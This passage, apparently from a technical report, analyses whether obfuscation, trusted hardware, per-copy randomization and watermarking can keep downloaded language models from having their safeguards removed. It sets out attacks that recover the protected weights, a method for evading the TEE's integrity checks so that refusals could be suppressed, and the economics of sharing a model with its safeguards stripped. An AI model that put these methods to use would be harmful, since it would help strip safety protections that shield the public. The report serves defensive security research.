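The graphics card computes the product in brackets, and the TEE does the rest. A mask of independent random numbers would hide $W$ very well, but the TEE would need as many multiplications to compute $XR$ as to compute $XW$. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this defeats the purpose of using the graphics card. The table shows how much computation the alternatives take for one token and a matrix 4,096 numbers wide.

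| Change to the weights | What the TEE does to restore the result | Multiplications or divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Puts the numbers back in order | none |
| Scaling | Divides each number by its factor | 4,096 |
| Mask of rank one | Multiplies by two single vectors | 8,192 |
| Sparse mask on 1 percent of the weights | Subtracts the effect of those entries | about 168,000 |
| Dense random mask | Repeats the full multiplication | about 16.8 million |

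Most published schemes use transformations that a trusted execution environment (TEE) can undo with little computation. TransLinkGuard permutes the weights, SOTER scales them, NNSplitter adds a sparse mask and LoRO adds a low-rank one. The structure that makes these transformations easy to undo also gives an attacker a pattern to look for.

### ArrowMatch, and a repair that lasted a year

Permutation moves a column of the weight matrix and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction. Wang, Dong and colleagues used this in an attack called ArrowMatch, which compares the scrambled weights with a public reference model, much like the attacks on PaRaMS. Fine-tuning hardly changes the columns' directions either. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular, a fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from its original in the base model and 0.80 from the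 next closest column.

ArrowMatch pairs each scrambled column with the base column closest in direction and adjusts its length to match. The attacker then briefly trains the result on labeled examples equal to less than 1 percent of the original training data. In tests on five schemes and four models, the attack put at least 99.98 percent of the columns back in the right place wherever the paper reports this figure.

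The team compared the resulting copies with those from two other attacks. In the black-box attack, the attacker could only train the public base model on the same few examples. In the unshielded attack, the model had no protection and the attacker started from the real weights. On average, ArrowMatch reached 1.67 times the accuracy of the black-box attack, and the unshielded attack reached 1.70 times. In a test classifying sentences as positive or negative with BERT-Base, a small text model, the black-box copy scored 55.3 percent, the ArrowMatch copy of a TransLinkGuard model 91.7 percent and the unshielded copy 91.9 percent. The schemes did stop an unaware attacker, who trained directly on the scrambled weights and reached only 0.64 times the black-box accuracy, close to guessing.

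The same paper proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which turns the columns as well. The developer picks a secret vector $v$ and replaces each column $w_i$ with

$$\bar w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and then shuffles the columns. All columns share the same $v$, so the TEE needs only one extra matrix-vector product, $Xv$. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with this protection, compared with 23.3 seconds inside the TEE. ArrowMatch fell to 1.10 times the black-box accuracy. Wang, Dong and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights amounts to learning with errors, a problem whose difficulty underlies much of modern cryptography.

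*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. The ArrowCloak paper only rewrote its own equation to resemble learning with errors, and the resemblance was imperfect because the rounding left the two sides on different scales.

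A scheme can be secure even if its proof is flawed, so Liu and colleagues also built an attack, ArrowRevelio. Suppose two columns are $(4, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 3, 0)$, and $v$ is $(0, 0, 1)$. Adding 20 times $v$ to the first and subtracting 30 times $v$ from the second gives $(4, 1, 20)$ and $(1, 3, -30)$. These point in almost opposite directions, but setting the third coordinate to zero recovers the originals. In a real matrix, $v$ does not line up with a coordinate, so the attacker has to find it. This is easy because nearly every released column contains some multiple of $v$, which makes $v$ the direction in which the columns vary most. A standard singular value decomposition found this direction to within 0.032 degrees, even in the worst layer of the three models where the team measured it.

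ArrowRevelio removes this direction, matches what remains to the public base model, and then estimates each column's scale and share of $v$. It needs one exposed copy and no training data or queries. On six combinations of model and task, it returned 99.92 to 100 percent of the columns to their original positions. Three recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. The attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds.

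A developer could use many secret directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base:

| Secret directions | Recovered model's agreement with the original | TEE's extra arithmetic, compared with doing all the protected multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48 percent agreement is no better than chance. But at that point the trusted execution environment (TEE) does as much arithmetic as it would without a graphics card. Workloads here are measured in operations, and actual running times would depend on the hardware.

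### Collapse: one attack on the whole family

Zhou and colleagues went after all the cheap schemes together in September 2026. They proved that combining permutations, scalings, sparse masks and low-rank masks, in any order, always gives something of the form

$$\tilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi,$$

where $S$ is sparse, $L$ has low rank, $D$ scales the columns and $\Pi$ permutes them. For example, scaling after a permutation has the same effect as a different scaling before it, and a low-rank mask still has low rank after someone scales and shuffles its columns. Stacking more layers of the same tricks therefore adds nothing new for an attacker to solve.

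The Collapse attack removes the parts of the obfuscation one at a time. The low-rank mask affects only a few directions, so the columns remain visible in all the others. The sparse mask leaves nearly every entry unchanged, so each column keeps almost the same direction. After removing the low-rank mask, the attacker can therefore match the columns to those of the public base model with the sparse mask still in place. The entries that differ most from the matching base column are probably the ones the sparse mask changed. The attacker replaces those with the base model's values and trains briefly on less than 1 percent of the task data.

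The team tested the attack on BERT-Base, the image model ViT-Base, and two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task. For comparison, average accuracy was 62.5 percent for a black-box attacker and 91.1 percent for an attacker with unprotected weights.

| Scheme | Training on the scrambled weights | After Collapse |
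|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter (sparse mask) | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO (low-rank mask) | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP (scaling) | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard (permutation) | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak (permutation, scaling and low-rank mask) | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four kinds combined | 39.7% | 90.0% |

None of the schemes kept the attacker's accuracy more than about a point below that of the unprotected weights. Each result comes from a single random seed, but the results are so consistent that this hardly matters.

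Zhou and colleagues then proposed a repair that blends both columns and rows in pairs, so that no released column is a disguised copy of a single original. Against Collapse, it held the attacker to 62.2 percent on average, about the black-box level. But they did not adapt the attack to the new scheme, and they claim no general security for the repair. ArrowCloak looked nearly as good when its designers tested it against ArrowMatch. On Qwen2.5-0.5B's sentiment task, however, the attacker reached 66.9 percent, compared with 51.2 percent for black-box access, so the scrambled weights may still have leaked something. An informed attacker would probably start by looking for pairs of columns in the public base model that fit each blended column.

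### Changing the key gives the attacker more to work with

Several of these schemes, including SOTER, LoRO and ArrowCloak, replace the key periodically. This moving-target defense is meant to stop an attacker from collecting observations under a single key. Collapse exploits the replacements, because each new key exposes another scrambled version of the same weights.

To combine two views, the attacker first has to work out which columns correspond. Suppose each view has its own mask of rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 released columns contain only 36 independent directions, 32 from the weights and 2 from each mask. Each mismatched column adds another direction, up to a maximum of 64. The attacker can line up the two views without knowing either key by swapping columns and counting the directions again.

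Four aligned views are enough to separate the changing masks from the unchanging weights. In tests on BERT-Base, this step aligned every column and recovered the low-rank mask almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that replacing keys more often can make theft easier. In the main experiments, the sparse mask stayed fixed while the other parts changed. The paper also outlines an attack for when the sparse mask changes too, but reports no experiment on it.

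An attacker can keep every scrambled copy of the weights, and unlike an old password, these copies remain useful after the key changes. Once the attacker has the unscrambled weights, changing the key makes no difference. Changing keys could still help against an attacker who had stolen only the current key and needed it to run the model. It doesn't help against ArrowRevelio, which needs only one scrambled copy.

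### Reused noise

Saini and colleagues found an attack that, unlike those above, doesn't compare the protected model with a related public model at any stage. TransLinkGuard hides some of a layer's inputs from the graphics card by adding random noise $m$ to the input $a$. The card then returns $(a+m)W = aW + mW$, and the TEE has to subtract $mW$. If the noise is fresh each time, computing $mW$ requires a full multiplication. On a shielded Llama 3 8B, this increased the wait for the first token from 3.6 seconds to 187 seconds.

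An attacker who controls the device can recover the secret order if the TEE takes the shortcut of storing a few noise vectors, say ten, along with their products with $W$, and mixing them in random proportions for each input. Every mixture lies within the same ten directions. The attacker first sends inputs of zero, so that the TEE returns only noise. About ten samples are enough to learn all ten directions and filter them out. The attacker then sends inputs with a single nonzero coordinate and sees where it comes out, which reveals the secret order one position at a time.

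For Llama 3 8B, this took about 14,000 queries and 6.2 minutes per layer, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers. A layer of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took 101 minutes. Storing more noise vectors made the attack proportionally slower but did not stop it. The recovered model matched the original's score of 82.3 percent on a set of school mathematics problems and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version. The team attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard that used the shortcut. Fresh noise would have defeated the attack but made the model nearly unusable.

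A second attack in the same paper may matter more for safeguards. SOTER and TSQP check the graphics card's work by hiding test inputs, whose answers the TEE already knows, among the real ones. These tests are also mixtures of a few stored vectors, so an attacker can recognize them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. Altering intermediate results this way might let the attacker suppress refusals while the model runs, without recovering any weights, though no one seems to have tried it.

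### Running the whole model on a protected graphics card

Recent server graphics cards have their own trusted execution environments, which removes the need for lightweight scrambling. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a chip whose signed report, called an attestation, proves that it is running approved software. If that software can generate text but cannot export or train the weights, an attacker cannot fine-tune the model.

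The slowdown from protected hardware is now modest. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), protected mode on NVIDIA's Hopper cards slows most language-model queries by less than 7 percent, and larger models and longer texts by close to nothing. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the card. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes other tests on the same generation of cards, in which throughput dropped substantially when the card handled many requests at once. It also describes PipeLLM, which overlaps the encryption with other work and serves models of up to 175 billion parameters at nearly full speed.

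By comparison, strong masking on unprotected cards is still slow and takes a lot of memory. *Maverick* (2026) reports a test of MOSAIC, a heavier masking scheme, on one trusted and three untrusted H200 cards. The masked weights took up about 290 gigabytes, and the untrusted cards alone needed 479 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to about two tokens per second.

Protected cards have two main weaknesses. The first is that few people own one. Liu and colleagues note that mature support is largely limited to recent NVIDIA server hardware, although *LLMs in Cloud* mentions TZ-LLM, which runs models on phones inside TrustZone with help from the phone's neural processor. The second is that TEEs leak. The studies of ArrowCloak, Collapse and reused noise all assume a perfect TEE, but Zhou and colleagues list earlier attacks that recovered weights by watching memory traffic or the patterns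 in encrypted memory. A device's owner has physical access to the chip and can take as long as they like to attempt such attacks. If a developer gives the same weights to a million devices, a successful attack on any one of them is enough for someone to publish the weights online.

### From stolen weights to removed safeguards

All of these experiments measured theft, and none tried to remove a safeguard. But an attacker must recover the weights of a model locked this way before using ordinary fine-tuning on it, and the protection has no effect after that. Fine-tuning an undefended model takes so little work that nearly all the difficulty would lie in recovering the weights.

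The recovered copy has to be good enough, and there is less evidence that it would be. ArrowMatch and Collapse produced classifiers, then improved them using examples from the task. A chat model has to write fluently on any subject, and small errors in its weights could add up. Further training could probably repair these errors, but only the attack on reused noise recovered a language model exactly.

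A more important difference is that in the theft experiments, a company has fine-tuned a public model to give it a private skill, and the attacker wants that skill. Someone who wants a model without safeguards might use the public base model instead. Locking the weights makes more sense for a developer who has trained a powerful model from scratch and released no unprotected version. ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse would then have no suitable public model to compare against. When Liu and colleagues gave ArrowRevelio an unrelated GPT-2 model as its reference, it put only 0.09 percent of the columns in the right place. Wang, Dong and colleagues accept that even simple scrambling may be viable in this situation. However, the attack on reused noise and attacks on the chip would still work, and even a perfect lock would leave the attacker with black-box access.

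### Is such a model still open?

The OML ("open, monetizable and loyal") proposal would let anyone download a model and run it on their own machine, but only with the owner's authorization. Saini and colleagues cite it as one of several calls for a "middle path" between hosted services and ordinary downloads. Protected hardware is one way to enforce the authorization, and the scheme is only as secure as the enforcement method it uses.

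People can download a model released on these terms, but they can run it only on approved hardware. They cannot alter it, study its internal workings, or keep using it if the owner stops issuing keys, so it is not open-weight in the usual sense. It still has some advantages over a hosted service, such as low delay and not having to send private data to the developer. A developer could allow some fine-tuning inside the TEE and screen the training data, as companies that offer fine-tuning on their own servers can do, but harmless-looking data can weaken refusals too.

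Controlling the keys also has a safety benefit that ordinary open releases lack. A developer who discovers a serious flaw could stop issuing keys for the old version and offer a corrected one, much as OpenAI withdrew its flawed GPT-4o update. This works only on devices that must renew their authorization, so a model that runs offline indefinitely would be as hard to recall as any other download.

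## Does giving each downloader a different copy help?

With per-copy randomization, a developer who publishes a model's weights transforms each downloader's copy differently. An edit that removes a safeguard from one copy may then not work on another, which can make it harder to share the edit as a small file. Downloaders can still alter their own copies or post the whole altered model.

### Moving targets in computer security

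Per-copy randomization is a form of moving-target defense, an idea from network and software security. The defender keeps changing a system, or varies it between machines, so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) compares this to a shell game and traces its roots to the 1970s, when engineers ran several versions of the same program to make systems more reliable. The premise is that no system can be perfectly secure, so the defender tries to waste the attacker's time.

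A well-known example is address space layout randomization. Many attacks on software depend on knowing where certain code is in memory. If the operating system loads the code at a random address each time, an attack written for a fixed address will usually just crash the program. Instruction-set randomization gives a machine its own secret encoding of the processor's instructions, so code an attacker injects won't run as intended. Cho and colleagues describe a survey in which security experts rated these two techniques best on cost and effectiveness.

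Changing a system's configuration helps only if the attacker does not know the current one, or if an attack that works on one instance fails on others. Address randomization depends on secrecy, and an attacker who can read the program's memory can find the code. Someone who downloads a model can read all of its weights, which rules out secrecy, so different copies can help only if an attack that works on one fails on others.

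### Switching between networks

Researchers applied moving target defenses to neural networks to stop deceptive inputs, usually images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, keep several networks on a server and pick one at random for each image. They assume an attacker who knows all the networks and how often the server uses each, but not which one will handle the next image.

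They tested this with three differently designed networks that read handwritten digits. The table shows the share of images each network misread under each attack. The last two columns give the average when the server picks each network equally often and when it uses the probabilities MTDeep calculates.

| Attack designed for | Convolutional network | Multilayer perceptron | Recurrent network | Equal choice | MTDeep's choice |
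|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.4% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 52.5% | 98.0% | 75.9% | 75.5% | 70.8% |
| Recurrent network | 25.4% | 61.9% | 90.4% | 59.2% | 70.8% |

MTDeep uses the recurrent network about two thirds of the time and the perceptron only 6 percent of the time. This makes the three attacks equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. Switching helps, since the best single network would misread 88.4 percent of images under its worst attack. But more than two thirds of the attacks still succeed, because an attack on one network often works on the others. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, switching among six networks raised accuracy under attack to 42 percent, from about 20 percent for most of the networks alone.

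Random switching can also increase errors. After Sengupta and colleagues trained the digit readers to resist deceptive images, picking among them equally often gave an error rate of about 24 percent under attack, compared with 20 percent for the best single network. The difference is uncertain because the strongest attack in that comparison used only 20 test images, but it has a clear explanation, since an equal choice sends some of the images to weak networks.

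### Making new networks after release

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, consider a driver-assistance system that reads road signs. They assume that attackers will get hold of the factory's network, so each car makes 20 networks of its own, each by adding random noise to the factory weights and retraining. The car takes a majority vote among them and treats disagreement as a sign of attack.

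Deceptive images that fooled the factory network every time fooled a single retrained network 7 percent of the time for digits and road signs, and 17 percent of the time for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When enough retrained networks voted, the system classified up to 98 percent of the deceptive images correctly. Producing 20 road-sign networks took about 45 minutes on the kind of small computer a car might carry.

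This depends on the attacker not having the new networks. Song and colleagues argue that extracting them would take physical access to the car, and that someone with such access could do more direct damage. A person who downloads a language model already has the equivalent of that access. Song and colleagues also consider a manufacturer that gives each product its own networks and never updates them. This is much closer to per-copy randomization, and they call it a weak form of moving-target defense.

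Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, tested how well attacks on old networks work against their replacements. Their system answers from a pool of ten networks and replaces the whole pool after 1,000 queries. They built deceptive images by querying the first pool, then tried the successful ones on four later pools. About 87 percent of these attacks stopped working on handwritten digits, but only 21 percent did on CIFAR-10, although every pool had fresh random noise and retraining. All the pools came from the same base network and apparently kept many of its weaknesses.

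Amich and colleagues also report large gains against what they call white-box attacks, but those attackers had only the weights of the base network, not those of the pool of networks that produced the answers. Their results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who holds the exact network in use.

### Different copies for different buyers

The closest published work to per-copy randomization is *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It describes a malicious buyer who experiments on their own car, finds a doctored road sign that fools it, and puts the sign where another buyer's car will pass. The seller wants the sign not to fool the second car.

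The seller can train every copy separately, with different random choices. A cheaper method leaves the trained network alone and changes its output. One version mixes the score of each class with that of a randomly chosen partner class. If $M(x)$ is the list of scores for image $x$, $\pi$ a secret reordering of the classes and $\alpha$ a fixed weight, the copy returns

$$M(x) + \alpha\,\pi\big(M(x)\big),$$

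scaled so that the scores add up to one. To change the answer, an attacker now has to lower two scores at once, and the pairing differs in every copy. Another version adds a component that creates false trails, steering the attacker's search toward weak spots that exist only in that copy.

The table shows how often a deceptive image that worked on one copy also worked on another. Hop Skip Jump and GeoDA are attacks that use only the classifier's outputs.

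| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10, Hop Skip Jump | CIFAR-10, GeoDA | Road signs, Hop Skip Jump | Road signs, GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.8% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Mixed classes | 34.0% | 20.5% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| False trails | 2.5% | 9.2% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Separate training and false trails | 2.5% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

False trails did better than separate training in three of the four tests and slightly worse in the other. They lowered accuracy from 96.3 to 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8 to 95.3 percent on road signs. They required no extra training, whereas training a separate copy took about 3,800 seconds on one graphics card.

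These results do not carry over to open weights, because Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers cannot inspect their copies, which the seller either runs remotely or puts in protected hardware. A buyer who had the weights and code could find the added component and delete it, leaving a network identical to everyone else's.

These studies also differ from safeguard removal in a more basic way. In all of them, the attacker wants to fool somebody else's network, and the researchers measured whether deceptive inputs transfer between networks. None of them measured whether a safeguard survives changes to the weights. A person removing a safeguard alters the copy on their own machine, so they can succeed even if nothing they do would work on another copy.

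Recent work has the same focus. *HybridMTD* builds on MTDeep, combining several models to resist deceptive inputs. For language models, *EvoDefense* (2026) uses a second model to write defensive prompts and refine them as attacks change. It changes the prompts instead of the weights, so anyone running a downloaded model can leave the prompts out.

### Averaging over the randomness

An attacker who cannot predict a random choice can look for an attack that works on average over all the choices. For a deceptive image, this means finding a small change $\delta$ that solves

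$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log p_r(y\mid x+\delta)\big],$$

where $r$ is the defender's random choice, $p_r$ is the probability that the network then gives to the attacker's preferred label $y$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. At each step the attacker samples several values of $r$, averages the gradients and moves in that direction.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested three defenses that randomly alter an image before classifying it. They defeated two by averaging and the third with another adaptive attack. The randomness did slow the attacks and make them change the images more. Fewer than 20 iterations gave the attacker's chosen label an average probability of 0.8 without the randomness, but reaching even 0.6 with it took between about 20 and 140, depending on the defense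 and the amount of randomness. The delay may help when an attacker has only seconds to act, but someone who has downloaded a model can take as long as they need.

Weak tests can hide such failures. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) studied defenses that choose among several networks at random, which had seemed more robust than a single hardened network. They showed that the usual adaptive test overstated this robustness, and that under a better attack the random ensembles were more vulnerable than a single network hardened in the standard way. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) drew ten networks at random from a pool of 100. This stopped the mildest attacks built using another random ten, but worked less well against attacks designed to cause more confident errors.

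Someone with several copies of a language model could apply the same idea to the weights. With $k$ copies $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, they would look for a single edit $\Delta$ that removes the safeguard from all of them:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(\theta_i+\Delta).$$

This would probably work for copies that the developer has only lightly retrained, because each weight keeps roughly the same role. It would work poorly for copies with different random reorderings or rotations, but the holders of those copies have a better method, described below.

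### What a removal costs when the copies differ

Once someone downloads a copy, the developer cannot replace it on a schedule, and the holder can work on it for months. Removing the safeguard from that copy takes about as much work as it would if everyone had the same file, since reordering and rotating the weights barely slow fine-tuning. Giving each downloader a different copy can only make the result harder to spread.

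Suppose that $N$ people want the model without its safeguards. The first removal costs $C$, and adapting it to another copy costs $r$. Leaving out download costs, the group's total bill depends on what they share:

| What the first person shares | Everyone has the same file | Everyone has a different copy |
|---|---|---|
| A small adapter | $C$ | $C + (N-1)\,r$ |
| The whole altered model | $C$ | $C$ |

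If $C$ is \$200, $r$ is \$1 and $N$ is 10,000, sharing an adapter costs the group \$200 with identical copies and \$10,199 with different ones. The total is about 51 times as large, but each additional person pays only \$1. If they share the whole altered model instead, nobody has to adapt anything and the total stays at \$200.

The whole model is a much bigger file than an adapter. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A rank-16 adapter for Llama 3 8B takes up about 27 megabytes if it covers only the attention matrices, and about 84 megabytes if it also covers the feedforward matrices. At 100 megabits per second, the larger adapter downloads in about 7 seconds and the model in about 21 minutes.

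So giving each person a different copy adds no more work for them than adapting the adapter or downloading the full altered model, whichever is easier. Someone who does not have the model yet has no extra work, because they need to download 16 gigabytes either way and can take the altered version. The extra download matters more for very large models. A model with a trillion weights would be 2 terabytes at the same precision and take about 44 hours to download on that connection, but few people who can run such a model depend on a home connection.

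People who remove a model's safeguards already share the whole modified model, most often in compressed form. At four bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes.

The first person can also publish the training script and data. Others can then run the script on their own copies without knowing how the copies differ. This limits $r$, since nobody would spend more on adapting an edit than on repeating the removal, which may cost only tens of dollars.

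### Copies that differ only in form

If the copies differ only by function-preserving changes, adapting an edit from one to another should take very little work. In the earlier two-neuron network, suppose one person holds $a = (5, 0)$ and $b = (2, 1)$, and another holds the rotated copy, $a' = (3, 4)$ and $b' = (0.4, 2.2)$. Both networks output 10 for an input of 1. The first person finds that subtracting 2 from the first entry of $b$ brings the output to 0. The same subtraction on the second copy gives $b' = (-1.6, 2.2)$ and an output of 4, so the edit does not transfer directly.

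The two holders can now compare copies. They need a matrix $R$ with $Ra = a'$ and $Rb = b'$, and these two conditions determine it completely:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $R$ to the edit $(-2, 0)$ gives $(-1.2, -1.6)$. Adding this to $b'$ gives $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and the output is $3 \times (-0.8) + 4 \times 0.6 = 0$, as intended.

In general, let the two copies be $A_1\theta$ and $A_2\theta$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the developer's secret transformations. An edit $\Delta$ to the first copy becomes $A_2A_1^{-1}\Delta$ on the second. To transfer the edit, the holders need only $A_2A_1^{-1}$, which they can work out from their two files without learning either secret or seeing the original weights.

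Matching two copies is easier than the matching attacks on merging defenses, because the underlying weights are identical and an attacker can match them exactly, apart from rounding. A rotation of the residual stream is especially easy to find. In Llama 3 8B, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers has 128,256 rows and only 4,096 columns, so comparing the tables from two copies gives far more equations than finding the rotation requires.

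Giving each downloader a differently randomized copy undermines one of the few advantages of releasing only transformed weights. If a developer trains a model from scratch and never publishes the original, attackers have no reference model. But when the copies differ, attackers can use each one as a reference for the others. Replacing the keys in protected hardware creates a similar problem because it gives attackers several views of the same weights.

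### Copies trained to differ

To make copies that nobody can align with each other, the developer would have to make them differ in what they compute. That requires training, and how much depends on how different the copies need to be. In Song and colleagues' experiments, retraining a slightly altered network took 11 to 18 passes over the data, while training from scratch took 22 to 44. Networks trained from scratch also resisted transferred attacks better.

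Lightly retraining each copy of a language model probably does not help enough, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that an adapter made for one copy should mostly work on another. Rotating the retrained copies as well would not help much, because matching the copies to each other still works when the differences are this small.

Training every copy from scratch would make the copies truly different, but it is infeasible for a popular model because millions of downloads would require millions of training runs. Each copy would also behave a little differently, so the developer would have to test the safety of every one. A developer could instead train a few versions and distribute them at random, but attackers would then need to remove the safeguards only once for each version.

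Training separate models does not fully stop edits from spreading, because a method such as *Trans-LoRA* can still transfer an adapter from one model to another. Using such a method makes $r$ larger, but $r$ is still far below the developer's cost of training another model.

Function-preserving copies take little computation by comparison. Rotating an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 4,096 multiplications per weight, or about 33 trillion in all, which a modern server graphics card can do in seconds. But the developer would have to generate and send a separate 16-gigabyte file for each download. Everyone who downloads from an unofficial mirror gets the same file, so the developer would also have to stop people from passing their copies on, which is hard to reconcile with an open release.

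### When recipients pool their copies

Zhang and colleagues also tested collusion between buyers. They gave the colluders full access to the weights of several copies, which is more than they allowed a single buyer. The colluders averaged the outputs of their copies, searched for images that fooled the average, and kept only those that also fooled each copy. As the number of colluders grew, success against a new copy rose gradually and the benefit of the false trails shrank roughly linearly.

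That result depends on the copies computing different functions. If the copies have different weights but compute the same function, averaging their outputs achieves nothing because the outputs are already the same, and two colluders can recover the exact relation between their copies. One person can do this alone by downloading the model twice. The developer could limit this by checking people's identities, but if one careless or hostile recipient posts their copy, everyone else has a second file to compare with their own.

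### Tracing a leaked copy

Different copies can also show who leaked one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a seller could record the peculiarities of each copy and trace a deceptive image to the buyer whose copy produced it, but they leave this for future work. The developer of an open-weight model would more likely want to trace an altered model that someone has posted online.

A secret reordering works as a label only until the recipient reorders the neurons again. If they choose the new order uniformly at random, the combined order is also uniformly random, whatever order the developer chose, so the posted file contains no information about which ordering the recipient received. Reordering takes seconds, and the recipient doesn't need to know that a label exists.

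A label made of tiny changes to the weights should last longer. Suppose the developer adds independent random noise with standard deviation $m$ to each of the $n$ weights in a copy and keeps a record of it. When an altered model appears online, the developer matches it to the original, subtracts the original weights, and checks whether the remainder correlates with anyone's recorded noise. Matching helps the developer here, just as it helps attackers elsewhere. If $k$ recipients average their aligned copies, and later training moves a typical weight by $t$, each colluder's noise stands out by about

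$$\frac{m\sqrt{n}}{k\,t}$$

standard deviations, provided $t$ is much larger than $m$. With 8 billion weights, 100 colluders and training changes ten times as large as the noise, this comes to about 89. A threshold of six would produce almost no false matches among three million recipients.

This calculation is optimistic, because the attacker could distill the model into a new one, which would not inherit the noise. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a label survives when people try to remove both it and a language model's safeguards. The developer also needs to know who received each copy, which an anonymous account doesn't reveal. Even a known recipient may be innocent, because someone could have stolen the copy by hacking their computer.

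Tracing cannot bring back a model that someone has posted, so it helps only by deterring leaks. It suits a limited release much better than a public download page, because the recipients are a few hundred vetted companies or laboratories that have signed contracts and have reputations to lose.

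## What do the impossibility theorems on program obfuscation rule out?

Most of the schemes so far scramble the weights but leave a pattern that an attacker can find, such as neurons that still resemble those of a public model. Program obfuscation is more ambitious. It aims to scramble a whole program so thoroughly that its code is useful only for running it. In 2001, cryptographers proved that no method can do this for every program. Their theorem leaves open whether some method could do it for a particular language model.

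Programmers have long scrambled code with tools that rename variables, insert junk instructions and tangle the order of steps. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2017) surveyed these tools in *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* and found that none had well-studied security. The tools' designers mostly measured how confusing the code had become rather than how much an attacker could still work out from it. Cryptographers wanted a definition of obfuscation precise enough to use in proofs.

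### What a perfect obfuscator would have to do

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012, the journal version of the 2001 paper) mostly treats a program as a circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns one string of bits into another. A language model also becomes a circuit once its input length and numerical precision are fixed.

An obfuscator $O$ turns a circuit $C$ into a scrambled circuit $O(C)$, usually with the help of random choices. The new circuit must compute the same function, and its size may exceed the original's only polynomially, meaning by no more than some fixed power. The security condition is that for every efficient attacker $A$ there is an efficient simulator $S$ such that, for every circuit $C$,

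$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C))=1]-\Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|})=1]\Big|\;\le\;\mu(|C|).$$

The attacker reads the scrambled code and outputs a single bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the program. The simulator receives only the circuit's size, $|C|$, and black-box access to the circuit, denoted by the superscript. The error $\mu$ must shrink faster than one divided by any power of the size. Under this definition, called virtual black-box obfuscation, someone who can only query the program can decide almost as reliably anything an attacker can decide by reading the code.

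The restriction to one bit is necessary. If attackers could output longer strings, they could output the scrambled program itself, and nobody can produce a working copy of a hard-to-learn program from queries alone.

Even with this restriction, the definition would give a model's developer a lot of protection. An attacker might alter the scrambled model, run the altered version on a harmful request and report one bit of the reply. The definition requires that someone with only black-box access could obtain the same bit about as often, with at most polynomially more work.

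### A program whose code gives more away than its answers

The proof that this is impossible uses two small programs. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be secret random strings of $k$ bits, and define

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 00\ldots0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad D(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$C$ works like a password check that returns a secret when the password is right. $D$ takes another program $P$ as input, runs it on the password and checks whether $P$ returns the secret.

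Someone who has the code of both programs can run $D$ on $C$ and get 1. Scrambling does not prevent this, because $D$ only runs the program it receives, and a scrambled $C$ still outputs $\beta$ on input $\alpha$.

Someone who can only query the programs is stuck. With $k = 128$, a person who tried a billion passwords a second for a century would cover about one in $10^{20}$ of the possibilities. They could also write programs of their own and send them to $D$, but each would have only one chance in $2^{128}$ of turning the right password into the right secret. They therefore cannot tell $C$ apart from a program $Z$ that always outputs zeros, whereas the person with the code can:

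| Programs | Result of running $D$ on the other program's code | What queries return in practice |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ and $D$ | 1 | only zeros |
| $Z$ and $D$ | 0 | only zeros |

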